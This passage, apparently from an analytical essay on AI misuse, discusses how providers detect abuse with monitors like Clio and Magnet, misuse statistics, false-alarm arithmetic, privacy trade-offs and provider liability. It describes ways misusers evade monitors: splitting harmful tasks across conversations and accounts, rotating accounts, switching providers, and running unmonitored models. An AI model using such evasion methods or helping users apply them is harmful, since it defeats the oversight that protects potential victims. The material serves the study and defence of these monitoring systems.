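For example, someone may have used Claude to write working malware but not attacked anyone yet. An investigator who ranked accounts by the product would put this account last, just when a ban could do the most good. Guru and colleagues give another example, an inexperienced user who accidentally creates an exploit that can spread by itself. Intent is zero, so the product is also zero, but a provider would still want to know about the exploit.

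Addition has the opposite weakness. An account with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 also averages 0.57, although its user may already have hurt people. The product of its scores is 0.18. Anthropic's weights give it 56.5 points, three fewer than the account with no impact. In practice the gap would probably be smaller or reversed, because investigators count potential consequences and would rarely give working malware a zero for impact.

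Guru and colleagues accept that their score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It is meant to show which accounts deserve attention, and addition works for that. Multiplication is better for forecasting damage, because an attack with no chance of success causes no damage.

Neither method measures uplift. An expert who could have managed without Claude gets more points for skill than a novice who couldn't, although the novice gains more from the model. Leaving skill out of the score changed the ranking little, and the six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order. But the rest of the score still doesn't account for what each user could have done by other means.

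### More dangerous users or better detection

The share of these accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to March 2026 to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that attackers increasingly use AI for live operations inside networks, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise. Suppose 1,000 riskier users and 2,000 low-risk users misuse Claude in the same way in each half of the year. If Anthropic catches a tenth of each group in the first half, 100 of its 300 banned accounts (33%) are riskier ones. If it catches a quarter of the riskier users and still a tenth of the others in the second half, the riskier share rises to 250 of 450 (56%).

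Better detection alone could explain this result only if Anthropic had become two and a half times as good at finding riskier users, which is a lot in six months. A smaller improvement combined with a real change in behaviour seems more likely. The study also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which adds uncertainty because a more thorough investigation is more likely to uncover something serious. Claude also improved over the year. The score includes what the model can contribute, so some accounts may have scored higher because similar users had a more capable tool, which would be a real effect of AI. Anthropic could test the detection explanation by applying its early detection methods to the later accounts and counting how many they would have missed.

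### The argument that AI adds little

For propaganda, the best-known sceptical case comes from Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They discuss misinformation in general, including false content that people spread on purpose. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. False content was already cheap and plentiful before generative AI.
2. What limits its effect is people's attention and the cost of reaching them.
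3. AI mainly makes content cheaper to produce, and does little to help it reach people.
4. AI therefore adds little to the harm.

Simon and colleagues also argue that most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, while a small group of very active users consumes most of the misinformation. Those users seek it out because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan, and they already have more of it than they can read. AI can also help honest journalists make reliable news more appealing. Because reliable content is so much more common, Simon and colleagues estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to shift the balance toward misinformation.

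OpenAI's October 2025 report supports them in one respect, finding that threat actors across many kinds of operation were adding AI to their existing methods rather than inventing new ones around it. For example, "Stop News", a Russian operation aimed partly at Africa, published videos with an AI newsreader. Its main X account had 172 followers, and no post there had more than four retweets. Fifty of its videos drew about 255,000 views in total on YouTube, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos further or that news media had cited them.

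### Testing the premises

Made-up headlines and photographs with misleading captions were cheap to produce before AI, but fluent articles in a foreign language and long conversations with individual targets cost more. An investigator at the company Alethea said that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence operations, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). But more firms competing for the same audience won't necessarily deceive more people.

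The claim about attention has the most evidence behind it, including the small audiences of most operations that providers have exposed, but it doesn't apply equally to every operator. One who can write 100 posts a day but get only 20 of them in front of real people would gain nothing from writing ten times as many. A broadcaster with airtime for 500 items a day and staff to write only 100 could use AI to fill the rest, and reach up to five times as many people if each item found its own audience. AI-written content should therefore help most where an operator already has an audience but too few writers. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with strong news media. It may be a poor guide to the Central African Republic, where a Russian operator had a radio station to supply with content.

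The weakest premise is that AI does little for distribution. OpenAI divides a typical scam into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that excites or frightens the target, and a "sting" that takes the money. One network, probably based in Cambodia, sent bulk text messages inviting Americans to WhatsApp groups about investing. Anyone who joined would soon see about six people discussing their investments, one an expert and the others with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had written every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one go. AI personas posed as the other investors, but only people whom the text messages had already brought in saw them.

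Conversation with individuals is a more serious problem for the sceptics. In a footnote, Simon and colleagues considered chatbots that befriend people at scale and then feed them misinformation, but set the idea aside as entirely speculative, which was reasonable in 2023. Since then, scammers have pasted their targets' messages into ChatGPT and had it reply as an invented investment expert, and the group that copied an Iranian activist had an AI agent talk to his contacts. In both cases, the AI did work that would have taken a person hours for each target. But the AI didn't find the targets. The scammers reached theirs through advertisements and mass messages, and the activist's contacts already knew him.

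A popular chatbot reaches many people, but the company that runs it has the most direct access to them. When researchers had a chatbot argue quietly for one side over eight weeks, opinions barely changed. Outsiders can try to reach the same users by publishing large amounts of text online for chatbots to find, but results so far have been mixed.

AI agents may change how disinformation spreads more than chatbots have. They can already run accounts, study which posts do well and approach editors with articles, all of which used to require staff. Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* agreed before the 2024 US election that many fears were overblown, but expected AI to change how misinformation spreads as well as how it is made. The sceptical argument is still convincing for posts sent to strangers who have no reason to read them, but much less so for fraud and personal deception, where a few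 willing listeners are enough and the long conversations used to be the expensive part.

### A different bottleneck in cyberattacks

The argument only partly applies to cyberattacks. Attack tools were also cheap and widely available before AI, and in October 2025 OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers new tactics or abilities. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so attackers asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. Eleven months later, Anthropic found that none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique.

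Phishing depends on someone noticing and believing a message, but an attack through a stolen password or unpatched software mostly takes skilled work, and AI agents can do much of that work. The lack of new techniques is therefore weak evidence that uplift is small, because attackers could use existing techniques against many more targets.

*Quantitative AI risk assessment* sets out a way to estimate the effect. It treats the expected annual damage as the number of attackers, times the attempts each one makes, times the chance of success, times the harm per success. Suppose that without AI, 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $5,000 of damage each time:

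100 × 10 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $100,000

If AI brings in 50 more attackers, doubles everyone's attempts and raises the chance of success to 3%, the damage becomes

150 × 20 × 0.03 × $5,000 = $450,000

The uplift is $350,000, although no single factor has more than doubled and each successful attack does no more harm than before. Separating the factors also shows where a defence would help. Banning accounts might reduce the number of attackers, while faster software updates would lower the chance of success.

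Real estimates are much harder, because researchers have to work out how a model's test results translate into each of these factors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a method that relies on structured expert judgements for this step. Errors also multiply, so if the experts overestimate AI's effect on each of three factors by 30%, the estimated damage will be about 2.2 times the true figure.

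As technical work gets easier, attackers may also be limited by the time people need to turn stolen data into money. If a gang can extort only ten companies at once, breaking into a thousand won't bring in a hundred times as much ransom as breaking into ten, though all thousand will still have had their data stolen.

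## Detecting misuse that no single conversation reveals

In April 2026, a China-based app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, the personas chatted with at least 25,000 people, who used up a message allowance and could buy more. Each conversation looked like the role-play that many legitimate companion apps offer. Anthropic found that the deception and the charging were "not visible from inside any exchange".

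An investigator could not recognise the fraud without knowing what the apps told their customers and how many personas one operator was running. The table shows how much more someone can see by judging units larger than a single exchange.

| What is judged | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | An openly harmful request or reply | Harm that depends on repetition or context |
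| One conversation or agent run | A harmful goal spread over several steps | Work that continues in a new conversation |
| One account | Repetition, and parts collected over weeks | One person using many accounts |
| A network of accounts | Shared subjects, wording and timing | Rare single cases, and work done with another provider's model |
| Several companies' records combined | An operation that splits its work or moves after a ban | Models that nobody monitors |

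The narrow levels are still necessary because a filter can stop a harmful reply before anyone reads it. A pattern across accounts takes time to form, and some of the harm has usually happened by then. One blocked exchange can also start a wider investigation. In May 2026, an Anthropic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research into making the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude.

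### Watching an agent at work

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and the harmful steps can look like routine maintenance. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test called CUAHarm to measure how well other models can spot this. They gave agents 52 malicious jobs on an isolated computer, such as disabling a firewall, while language models monitored them. The monitors caught 77% of the jobs on average, typically between 65% and 85%. They usually caught more than 90% of simpler harmful requests, such as one for a fake news story.

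One job was to copy someone's pictures to another folder so that a thief could upload them later. A monitor with access to the agent's instructions and reasoning detected the theft, but one given only the commands missed it, because an ordinary backup uses the same commands.

The 77% score is hard to interpret because Tian and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged every job as malicious would have scored 100%.

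Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, including harmless ones. In some transcripts, a user had split a harmful goal into requests that each seemed innocent. Given one harmful and one harmless transcript of this kind, the monitors they recommend would score the harmful one higher about 95% of the time.

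The monitors were much worse at telling when a task had become harmful than whether it had. In one transcript, an agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt work that still looks innocent, while one at message 71 would come after the theft. All the monitors were poor at raising their first alarm between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. A high score for recognising harm can therefore overstate how much harm a monitor would prevent.

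Having a second model read every step is also slow and expensive. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless agent runs, the classifier detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The classifier reduced the system's output speed by only 0.6% in one test, though it needed an extra processor.

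### Summarising one account's history

Hierarchical summarisation, the method that Sumers and colleagues use to spot patterns such as click farms, has four steps:

1. A model condenses each interaction into a few hundred tokens that record what the user wanted and what happened as a result.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites typical interactions.
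3. The model also assigns the report a level of harm, so that staff can look at the most worrying users first.
4. A reviewer reads the report and, if it seems to show a violation, opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

Summarizing each interaction makes the second step possible. If a user has 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each, they total 30 million tokens, which is too much for a model to read at once. Summaries of 300 tokens each total only 90,000.

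A conventional classifier looks for harms listed in advance. Here the model also has instructions to flag anything else plainly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which its list didn't specifically cover.

Anthropic staff compared a sample of the summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the use was harmful. A summary passed if it was rated "Mostly" or better, so it could still have minor faults. The ratings cover only summaries of single interactions, not the quality of the reports on whole users or how much misuse the system caught.

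Sumers and colleagues call the reports on users highly reliable but give no figure for their reliability. They checked the harm levels against reviewers' judgements. But the reviewers read the report first and opened the interactions only if the report looked worrying, so they could easily have missed misuse that it left out.

CUAHarm provides an outside test of hierarchical summarisation, which improved detection by up to 13%. Each job was a single task, so the test shows that summaries help with a long series of steps, but not whether they help with months of a user's history.

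*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested what happens when someone spreads a task over separate conversations. Across nine models and two harmful tasks, simulated attackers succeeded in 18.7% of attempts with a single message and in 37.4% with separate conversations. Success meant getting at least half of the parts the task required. Some models were no easier to exploit with separate conversations.

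Their detector, also called Magnet, keeps an inventory for each user. A model checks each conversation against an expert-written list of components for known kinds of attack and records which ones the assistant produced. Once recorded, a component stays in the inventory however many harmless conversations follow. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains enough of the components for one attack.

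On 336 test cases, Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks, while a detector that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6%. A third detector, which picked out a user's 20 most suspicious messages from all their conversations, caught 72.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across conversations, and only a little from the inventory. The inventory also doesn't include intent, so a web developer who has built a login page and an email template could get as high a score as a thief. It covers only attacks that experts have already broken down into parts.

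### Grouping conversations across accounts

Magnet assumes that each attacker uses one account. The Bangladeshi operator who mass-produced fake news rotated through 29 accounts, so each held only part of the work. One account can also have several users. Anthropic found an account that looked like a single customer but belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated clients. When someone steals an access key, their traffic blends in with the legitimate owner's, and a report on that account would describe both as one user.

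Clio, another system from Anthropic, looks for patterns across many accounts (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first notes a few features of each conversation, such as its subject and language. Software converts each subject description into a list of numbers, with similar subjects getting similar numbers, and uses these to group the conversations. A model then names and describes each group and arranges the groups under broader headings. Analysts can browse the groups on a map, coloured, for instance, by how often Claude refused. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

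In one run, Clio revealed a large group of conversations from many accounts, all containing requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to produce search-engine spam, and removed them. Some of the abuse Clio found varied in format, so a search for identical text would have missed it.

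In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% into the right broad category. That result measures how well Clio sorts conversations by subject, which is much easier than detecting abuse. Clio also needs many conversations to find a pattern, so it is little use for what Tamkin and colleagues call "a single example of extreme misuse". A filter on individual exchanges works better for that.

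Clio analyses a batch of past conversations, whereas *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that compares accounts while an attack is still going on. It groups related transcripts as they arrive and has a language model examine the few groups that look suspicious. The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks, each split into innocent-looking pieces, among 100 times as many harmless conversations. The monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks, compared with 55% for a monitor that read each transcript separately. Both wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the harmless conversations.

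The grouping also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers sent variations of the same prompt under different user names. But the advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and a large provider has far more harmless traffic than the simulation did.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is common in tests designed to study it but rare in real use. A detector's alarms are therefore much less reliable in real use than its test results suggest.

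Suppose 100 of a provider's one million accounts are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of innocent accounts. It correctly flags 95 accounts and wrongly flags 9,999. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts is malicious, although the detector seems excellent by both measures.

In general, if a share *b* of accounts is malicious, and the detector flags a share *t* of malicious accounts and a share *f* of innocent ones, the share of its alarms that are right is

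*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When malicious accounts are a tiny share of all accounts (*b*), the share of alarms that are right depends mostly on how often the detector flags innocent accounts (*f*). Catching all 100 malicious accounts instead of 95 would hardly change it. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about one in every 10,500 innocent accounts.

The provider can instead run a second check on the flagged accounts. If this check is as good as the first and its mistakes are independent, about 90 malicious accounts and 100 innocent ones remain flagged. At 15 minutes per account, staff would need about 48 hours to review them, compared with more than 2,500 hours for all the accounts the first check flagged. However, the two checks together miss ten malicious accounts.

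| Checks | Malicious accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two checks with independent mistakes | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two checks, where half the innocent accounts that fool the first also fool the second | 90 | 5,050 | 1.8% |

The last row shows how much depends on whether the checks are independent. Clio revealed that Anthropic's filters often wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Another filter trained on similar examples would probably make many of the same mistakes. A check that uses a different kind of evidence, such as who pays for the account or whose computers an agent contacts, is more likely to be independent.

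If half of Magnet's 336 test cases were attacks, its published scores imply that it caught 126 of 168 attacks and raised 6 false alarms on 168 harmless cases, so about 95% of its alarms were right. At the same rates, if 100 of a million accounts were malicious, Magnet would correctly flag 75 and wrongly flag about 35,700. Its false alarm rate may be lower for ordinary customers, because the harmless test cases seem to have included failed attacks. Six false alarms are also too few for a precise estimate. But even a rate ten times lower would produce more than 3,500 false alarms.

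The detectors can still be useful despite these problems. A false alarm does little damage if it triggers a quick automatic check, but an immediate ban can make someone lose their work.

### Tips from other companies and outside investigators

A good tip helps because it narrows the search to accounts that are much more likely to be malicious. If a tip points to 200 accounts, of which 20 are malicious, the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate correctly flags 19 and wrongly flags about two. More than 90% of its alarms are then correct, although the detector hasn't improved.

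OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan operator was one of two that led Anthropic to influence operations in its September 2026 report. The other came from outside investigators, INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, and led to the operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic could see what the operator had asked Claude to write, and the investigators' reporting independently confirmed who was involved, which gave a fuller picture than either had alone.

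The dating-app studio divided its work among several AI providers. Claude ran the personas, another company's small model suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired, and an image model made the profile pictures. A provider that saw only the pictures would have had little reason to suspect fraud. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies involved.

Sharing also matters after a ban, because one provider's ban can move misuse to a competitor that knows nothing about it. The operator of the virus-research platform regained access to Claude within days of the bans in May 2026, and the platform's developer changed it to send biology questions to other, more permissive models.

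Companies can also share mistakes. If one provider wrongly labels somebody a criminal and three others act on it, that person loses access to four services because of one error. The other providers' bans would look like confirmation but would add no new evidence. Anthropic avoided this in the Kenyan case by doing its own investigation. A provider with no legal duty to report can also withhold what it knows, and it may prefer to if the disclosure would embarrass it or help a competitor.

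### Privacy, wrongful bans and power

To compare conversations over weeks and across accounts, a provider has to keep and analyse far more of what people write, including things some of them would tell nobody else.

When Anthropic uses Clio to study general use of Claude, it discards groups of conversations that come from too few accounts, and a model removes any group whose description contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues explain that safety investigations use neither protection, and that a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Some loss of privacy is unavoidable, since a company can't ban an account it can't identify, but it means that the protections are weakest for the people whom identification could harm most.

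Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic doesn't keep their data, and Clio excludes conversations covered by such agreements with trusted organisations. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want such an agreement. The virus-research platform used a service that had one to hide its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through that service after the bans. Ending these agreements would close the gap, but it would also harm every customer who uses them honestly.

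The risk of wrongful bans also grows when a provider judges people by their resemblance to others. Clio once found many accounts that used the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually ban people for a single violation of this kind, but it removed these accounts because it concluded they were coordinated. It may well have been right, but people who had copied a popular prompt from the same forum would also look alike. Anthropic says it doesn't ban anyone automatically based on a Clio group, which is an important safeguard. To judge how well it works, outsiders would need to know how many bans the company later reversed.

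The same tools give providers considerable power over lawful activity. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to examine conversations about American politics. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules prohibited, such as writing campaign material. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic expects providers to learn things about threats that governments don't know, and it shares some of its findings with authorities.

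Governments use similar methods against their critics. According to the same report, a Chinese police unit used Claude to monitor online opinion and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. This differs from a search for fraud mainly in its purpose and in who can hold the searcher to account. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a system like Clio could threaten civil liberties, and describe limits on access and on how long Anthropic keeps data. For now, these are mostly rules the company sets for itself. Independent audits and a real right of appeal would make them easier to trust.

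The objection is strongest against reading every conversation in the hope of finding misuse. It is weaker when a tip or a blocked request gives investigators a specific reason to look, because they can then examine a few hundred accounts instead of a million. But someone has to notice the first sign, and for operations like the search-engine spam, that sign was a pattern across many conversations.

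### Models that nobody watches

When someone runs an open-weight model privately, no provider has any of these views of its use. A company that hosts such a model for customers can monitor them and could install a classifier like the one Alfano and colleagues built, but a threat actor who runs the model on their own computer can leave the classifier out.

Better monitoring also gives careful operators a reason to move to private models. Those who remain visible to providers will increasingly be the careless ones and those who need the most capable commercial models. If providers then detect less misuse, it may be because misuse has fallen or because it has moved to models they can't monitor.

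Investigators can still look for traces outside the model. Social media platforms see the posts, banks see the payments, and victims' networks record break-ins. The dating-app studio designed more than 20 versions of its apps to hide their connection, but it still had to offer them through Apple's and Google's stores. Anthropic gave both companies the identities behind the apps. If the studio had run every persona on its own computers, the stores could still have examined the apps, but they would have had to find the connection without Anthropic's help.

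## When a provider is responsible for what its users do

The studio behind the dating apps chose to deceive its customers, and most people would blame the studio rather than Anthropic, whose model wrote the messages. On the ordinary view, blame for a harm falls on the person who chooses it, so a locksmith who teaches classes isn't to blame if a student commits a burglary.

The provider of a hosted model, which runs on the provider's own computers, has roughly the power of a locksmith who could watch every student at work and take back the skill at any moment. The dispute over providers' responsibility resembles the American one over guns, in which one side says that guns kill people and the other that people do. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) takes up the sociologist Bruno Latour's discussion of those slogans and argues that anyone assigning responsibility should trace it through everyone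 who contributed to the action.

### Causing harm through somebody else

A theory of causation supports the ordinary view. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré, and later Sanford Kadish, held that nobody can strictly cause another person's fully voluntary act, because that person could have chosen otherwise. On this theory, a provider may influence a user's fraud but doesn't cause it.

Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, replies by comparing two murders. In one, a man asks a friend to kill his enemy and thinks there is a 60% chance the friend will do it. In the other, he builds a killing machine that works 60% of the time. The enemy dies in both cases, and Bazargan-Forward thinks the man is liable on the same basis in both, even though the friend freely chose to kill in the first. However, this man wants his enemy dead, while an ordinary provider doesn't want its customers to commit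 fraud.

In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) distinguishes the person who commits a wrong from an accomplice, but thinks both cause it. When somebody hires a hitman, only the hitman is the killer, but the client causes the killing through him. Gardner also explains that people are usually less to blame for failing to prevent a wrong than for enabling one, because most of us can control our own behaviour far more easily than we can police other people's. This reason is practical, so it applies less to a provider that can read a customer's requests and close the account.

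Gardner accepts what he calls the arms dealer's defence, "If I don't do it, somebody else will," only from a dealer who sells arms to prevent worse sales by others. A dealer who sells for profit can't use his rivals' sales as an excuse. Providers may also be tempted to use this defence, but by Gardner's test, a provider that knowingly serves a fraud gang bears some responsibility even if it adds little to what the gang could have done with a free model.

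The philosophers Lepora and Goodin try to separate the factors that make an accomplice blameworthy. As *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* summarises their account, blame equals

*RBC* + *RP*

where *R* is the accomplice's responsibility (how voluntary and informed the help was), *B* is how bad the wrong is, *C* is how much the help contributed, and *P* is how far the accomplice shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula makes the structure clear. A provider that never wanted its customers to commit fraud has a *P* of zero, which removes only the second term.

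*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) discusses a much broader view of responsibility, proposed by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, under which everyone who contributes causally to a harm is by default fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. Taken literally, that could include the company that supplied the electricity. The paper therefore examines whether toolmakers can foresee the harm and have enough power to prevent it, two usual conditions for blame. The maker of an attack tool may no longer meet either condition once a user connects a different AI model to it.

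### What makes a seller an accomplice in court

American courts generally require more than knowledge before they treat a seller as an accomplice. Mexico sued seven gun manufacturers for aiding dealers who sold to traffickers, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Merchants don't become liable just because they know that some buyers will misuse the goods, and Mexico hadn't identified the rogue dealers whom the manufacturers supposedly supplied.

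The Court contrasted two of its earlier cases. In one, a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine as a typical physician bought. The pharmacy also gave him discounts, used high-pressure sales methods and ignored warnings from the authorities, so a jury could convict it of assisting him. In the other case, Twitter and other social media companies allegedly knew that supporters of the terrorist group ISIS were using their platforms. The Court found that they had at most "stood back and watched", which was not enough.

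The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in a March 2026 copyright case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). The internet provider Cox had kept serving customers whom copyright holders repeatedly accused of piracy, and a jury had awarded $1 billion against it. The Court threw out the finding of liability because Cox had neither encouraged piracy nor tailored its service to it. In 1984, the Court had cleared the maker of the Betamax video recorder because the device had substantial lawful uses, but in 2005 it held the file-sharing company Grokster liable for actively encouraging piracy.

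The maker of a general-purpose model looks like the maker of the Betamax, while someone who advertises a chatbot for writing ransomware looks like Grokster. A provider that offered discounts to a known extortionist would be closer to the pharmacy. But these cases were about whether a company joined in somebody else's wrong. Negligence law has a less demanding test, which is whether the company took reasonable care. Lawfare explains that a company owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

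### The argument for a duty to act

The case for giving providers a duty to prevent misuse runs as follows:

1. The provider can foresee a pattern of misuse.
2. It can reduce that misuse.
3. Nobody else can do so as cheaply.
4. The cost to honest users is acceptable.
5. The provider therefore has a duty to act.

The conclusion also needs the moral premise that people who help make a serious harm possible should prevent it when they can do so without an unreasonable burden. Few people would reject that premise outright. People disagree more about whether the other four premises are true, and the answers vary with the kind of model.

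| Premise | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Model built for crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can foresee the misuse | Yes, and can sometimes identify the user | Yes, but rarely who will do it | Yes, since misuse is the selling point |
| Can reduce it | Yes, at any time | Mostly before release | Yes, by not selling the model |
| Can do so most cheaply | Often | Often not, after release | Yes, but won't do so willingly |
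| Acceptable cost to honest users | Depends on the safeguard | Depends on what the maker removes or withholds | Almost always |

The model built for crime is the easy case, and its seller usually shares the customers' purpose anyway. The other two need more work.

### What a provider can foresee

Providers publish reports about how people misuse their models, so they can probably foresee further misuse of the same kind, such as another phishing campaign. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that courts already use a manufacturer's internal risk assessments as evidence of which hazards it knew about. It argues that an AI developer likewise can't claim ignorance of a risk that appears in its system's logs.

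A provider may know that some customers will send phishing emails without knowing which ones. Abungu (2026) suggests that courts use clear categories that favour the injured person to decide whether a developer owes a duty of care. They would then examine the facts closely to decide whether the developer breached that duty and whether the breach was connected closely enough to the harm. Under this approach, a general forecast of misuse could be enough to create a duty of care without making the provider pay for every fraud.

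Tying responsibility to knowledge gives a company a reason not to look for misuse. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls liability lawsuits "actively perverse" in certain respects as a way of governing advanced AI, and notes that society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. Holding companies responsible for what they should have known would help, but an outsider would still have to work out what a proper search would have found.

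### Who can prevent it, and at what price

For a hosted model, the second premise is usually true, since the provider can change a filter or close an account at any time. The maker of an open-weight model has to do most of this work before release. Anderljung and Hazell note, for example, that the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion removed sexual images from the training data for version 2.0. A user who wanted the model to generate such images would have to train it further.

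Credit cards are a good precedent for the third premise. American law lets a cardholder dispute any unauthorised charge above $50, so banks bear most of the cost of fraud and have a reason to invest in security. Anderljung and Hazell use this as an example of how to give companies an incentive to prevent misuse that they enable but don't commit.

However, other parties can often act cheaply against misuse too. One study estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in blocking it, and email services block it without knowing who wrote the messages.

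The argument for holding a provider responsible also doesn't require the provider to be the cheapest preventer. Suppose an email service blocks 90% of phishing emails, and a model's provider can stop only half of them at the source. With both safeguards in place, 5% of the emails get through instead of 10%. The provider's safeguard is weaker, but it still halves the remaining harm, so it is worth having if it doesn't cost much. Being the cheapest preventer matters when only one party needs to act, and in most of the cases in earlier sections, several parties needed to act.

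### What honest users lose

Anderljung and Hazell offer a formula for the fourth premise. Their Misuse-Use Tradeoff multiplies two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio compares how strongly a restriction affects each:

(share of misuses caught ÷ share of honest uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught honest use)

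(At one point they define the Targetedness Ratio in words as the inverse of this, but only this version fits their argument.) The product of the two ratios is the harm prevented per unit of benefit lost. A product above 1 is an improvement, before counting the cost of running the restriction.

Suppose people use a model to write a million honest emails, worth $1 each to them, and 1,000 phishing emails that do an average of $100 of damage each. The Value Ratio is $100,000 of damage divided by $1,000,000 of value, or 0.1. The table compares two hypothetical safeguards, assuming a blocked email has no effect.

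| Safeguard | Phishing blocked | Honest emails blocked | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on each email | 60% | 10% | $60,000 | $100,000 | 0.6 |
| Review of accounts with many suspicious emails | 40% | 0.5% | $40,000 | $5,000 | 8 |

The filter stops more phishing than the account review, but it does more harm than good. The account review is well worth its drawbacks, which supports Anderljung and Hazell's suggestion that providers look at a user's behaviour across many outputs. If half of the blocked phishers switch to another model, the products fall to 0.3 and 4.

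Real decisions are harder because nobody knows the average value of an honest email, and because the total loss may not show who bears it. A filter that wrongly blocks one security researcher a hundred times may do more harm than one that wrongly blocks a hundred people once each.

### Three places to stop a phishing email

Anderljung and Hazell divide the path to harm into steps that they call the Misuse Chain. Someone acquires the necessary capabilities, including non-AI ones such as a list of addresses. The misuse then causes harm, and others respond. Society can intervene at each step.

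A limit on capability would make the model itself bad at writing phishing emails. This works poorly because a good phishing email reads like an ordinary message from a colleague or a shop, so a model that can't write phishing emails can't write ordinary messages either. A determined attacker with access to the parameters could also retrain the model.

Limiting access controls who can use a model without changing what it can do. The provider of a hosted model can log suspicious requests, and investigate or restrict users who keep making them. Honest users lose much less than they would if the model's abilities were limited, although they give up some privacy.

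Further along the chain, an email service can warn that the sender's address is suspiciously similar to one in the recipient's contacts. The warning works whether a person or an AI wrote the email. This makes it more useful than trying to detect AI writing, since a classifier OpenAI had recently released caught only 26% of AI-generated text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If the theft succeeds, a bank can refund the victim and the police can look for the thief.

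Anderljung and Hazell think the most effective measures against phishing may be those that limit the harm from emails already sent. Later measures are generally better targeted because more of the facts are known by then. Anderljung and Hazell make an exception for harms that are very hard to stop later, as with nuclear weapons. They make another for tools with hardly any honest use, such as DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from people in photographs, because nothing of value would be lost if such a tool were disabled entirely.

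### When everyone can get the model

Limits on capability and access depend on a few companies controlling the strongest models. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that this control weakens as models get cheaper to build. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained 56 models by 2024 using more computing power than GPT-3's training did. A government that wanted to keep a fixed level of ability out of circulation would have to supervise more and more small developers, and eventually perhaps individuals.

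Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt, by which they mean reducing the damage that a given ability does once it has spread. They describe three kinds of measure, illustrated here by a criminal who uses phishing to steal an arms manufacturer's secrets:

- *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company can keep its employees' names and contact details off the internet, and a credible threat of prosecution may deter the criminal.
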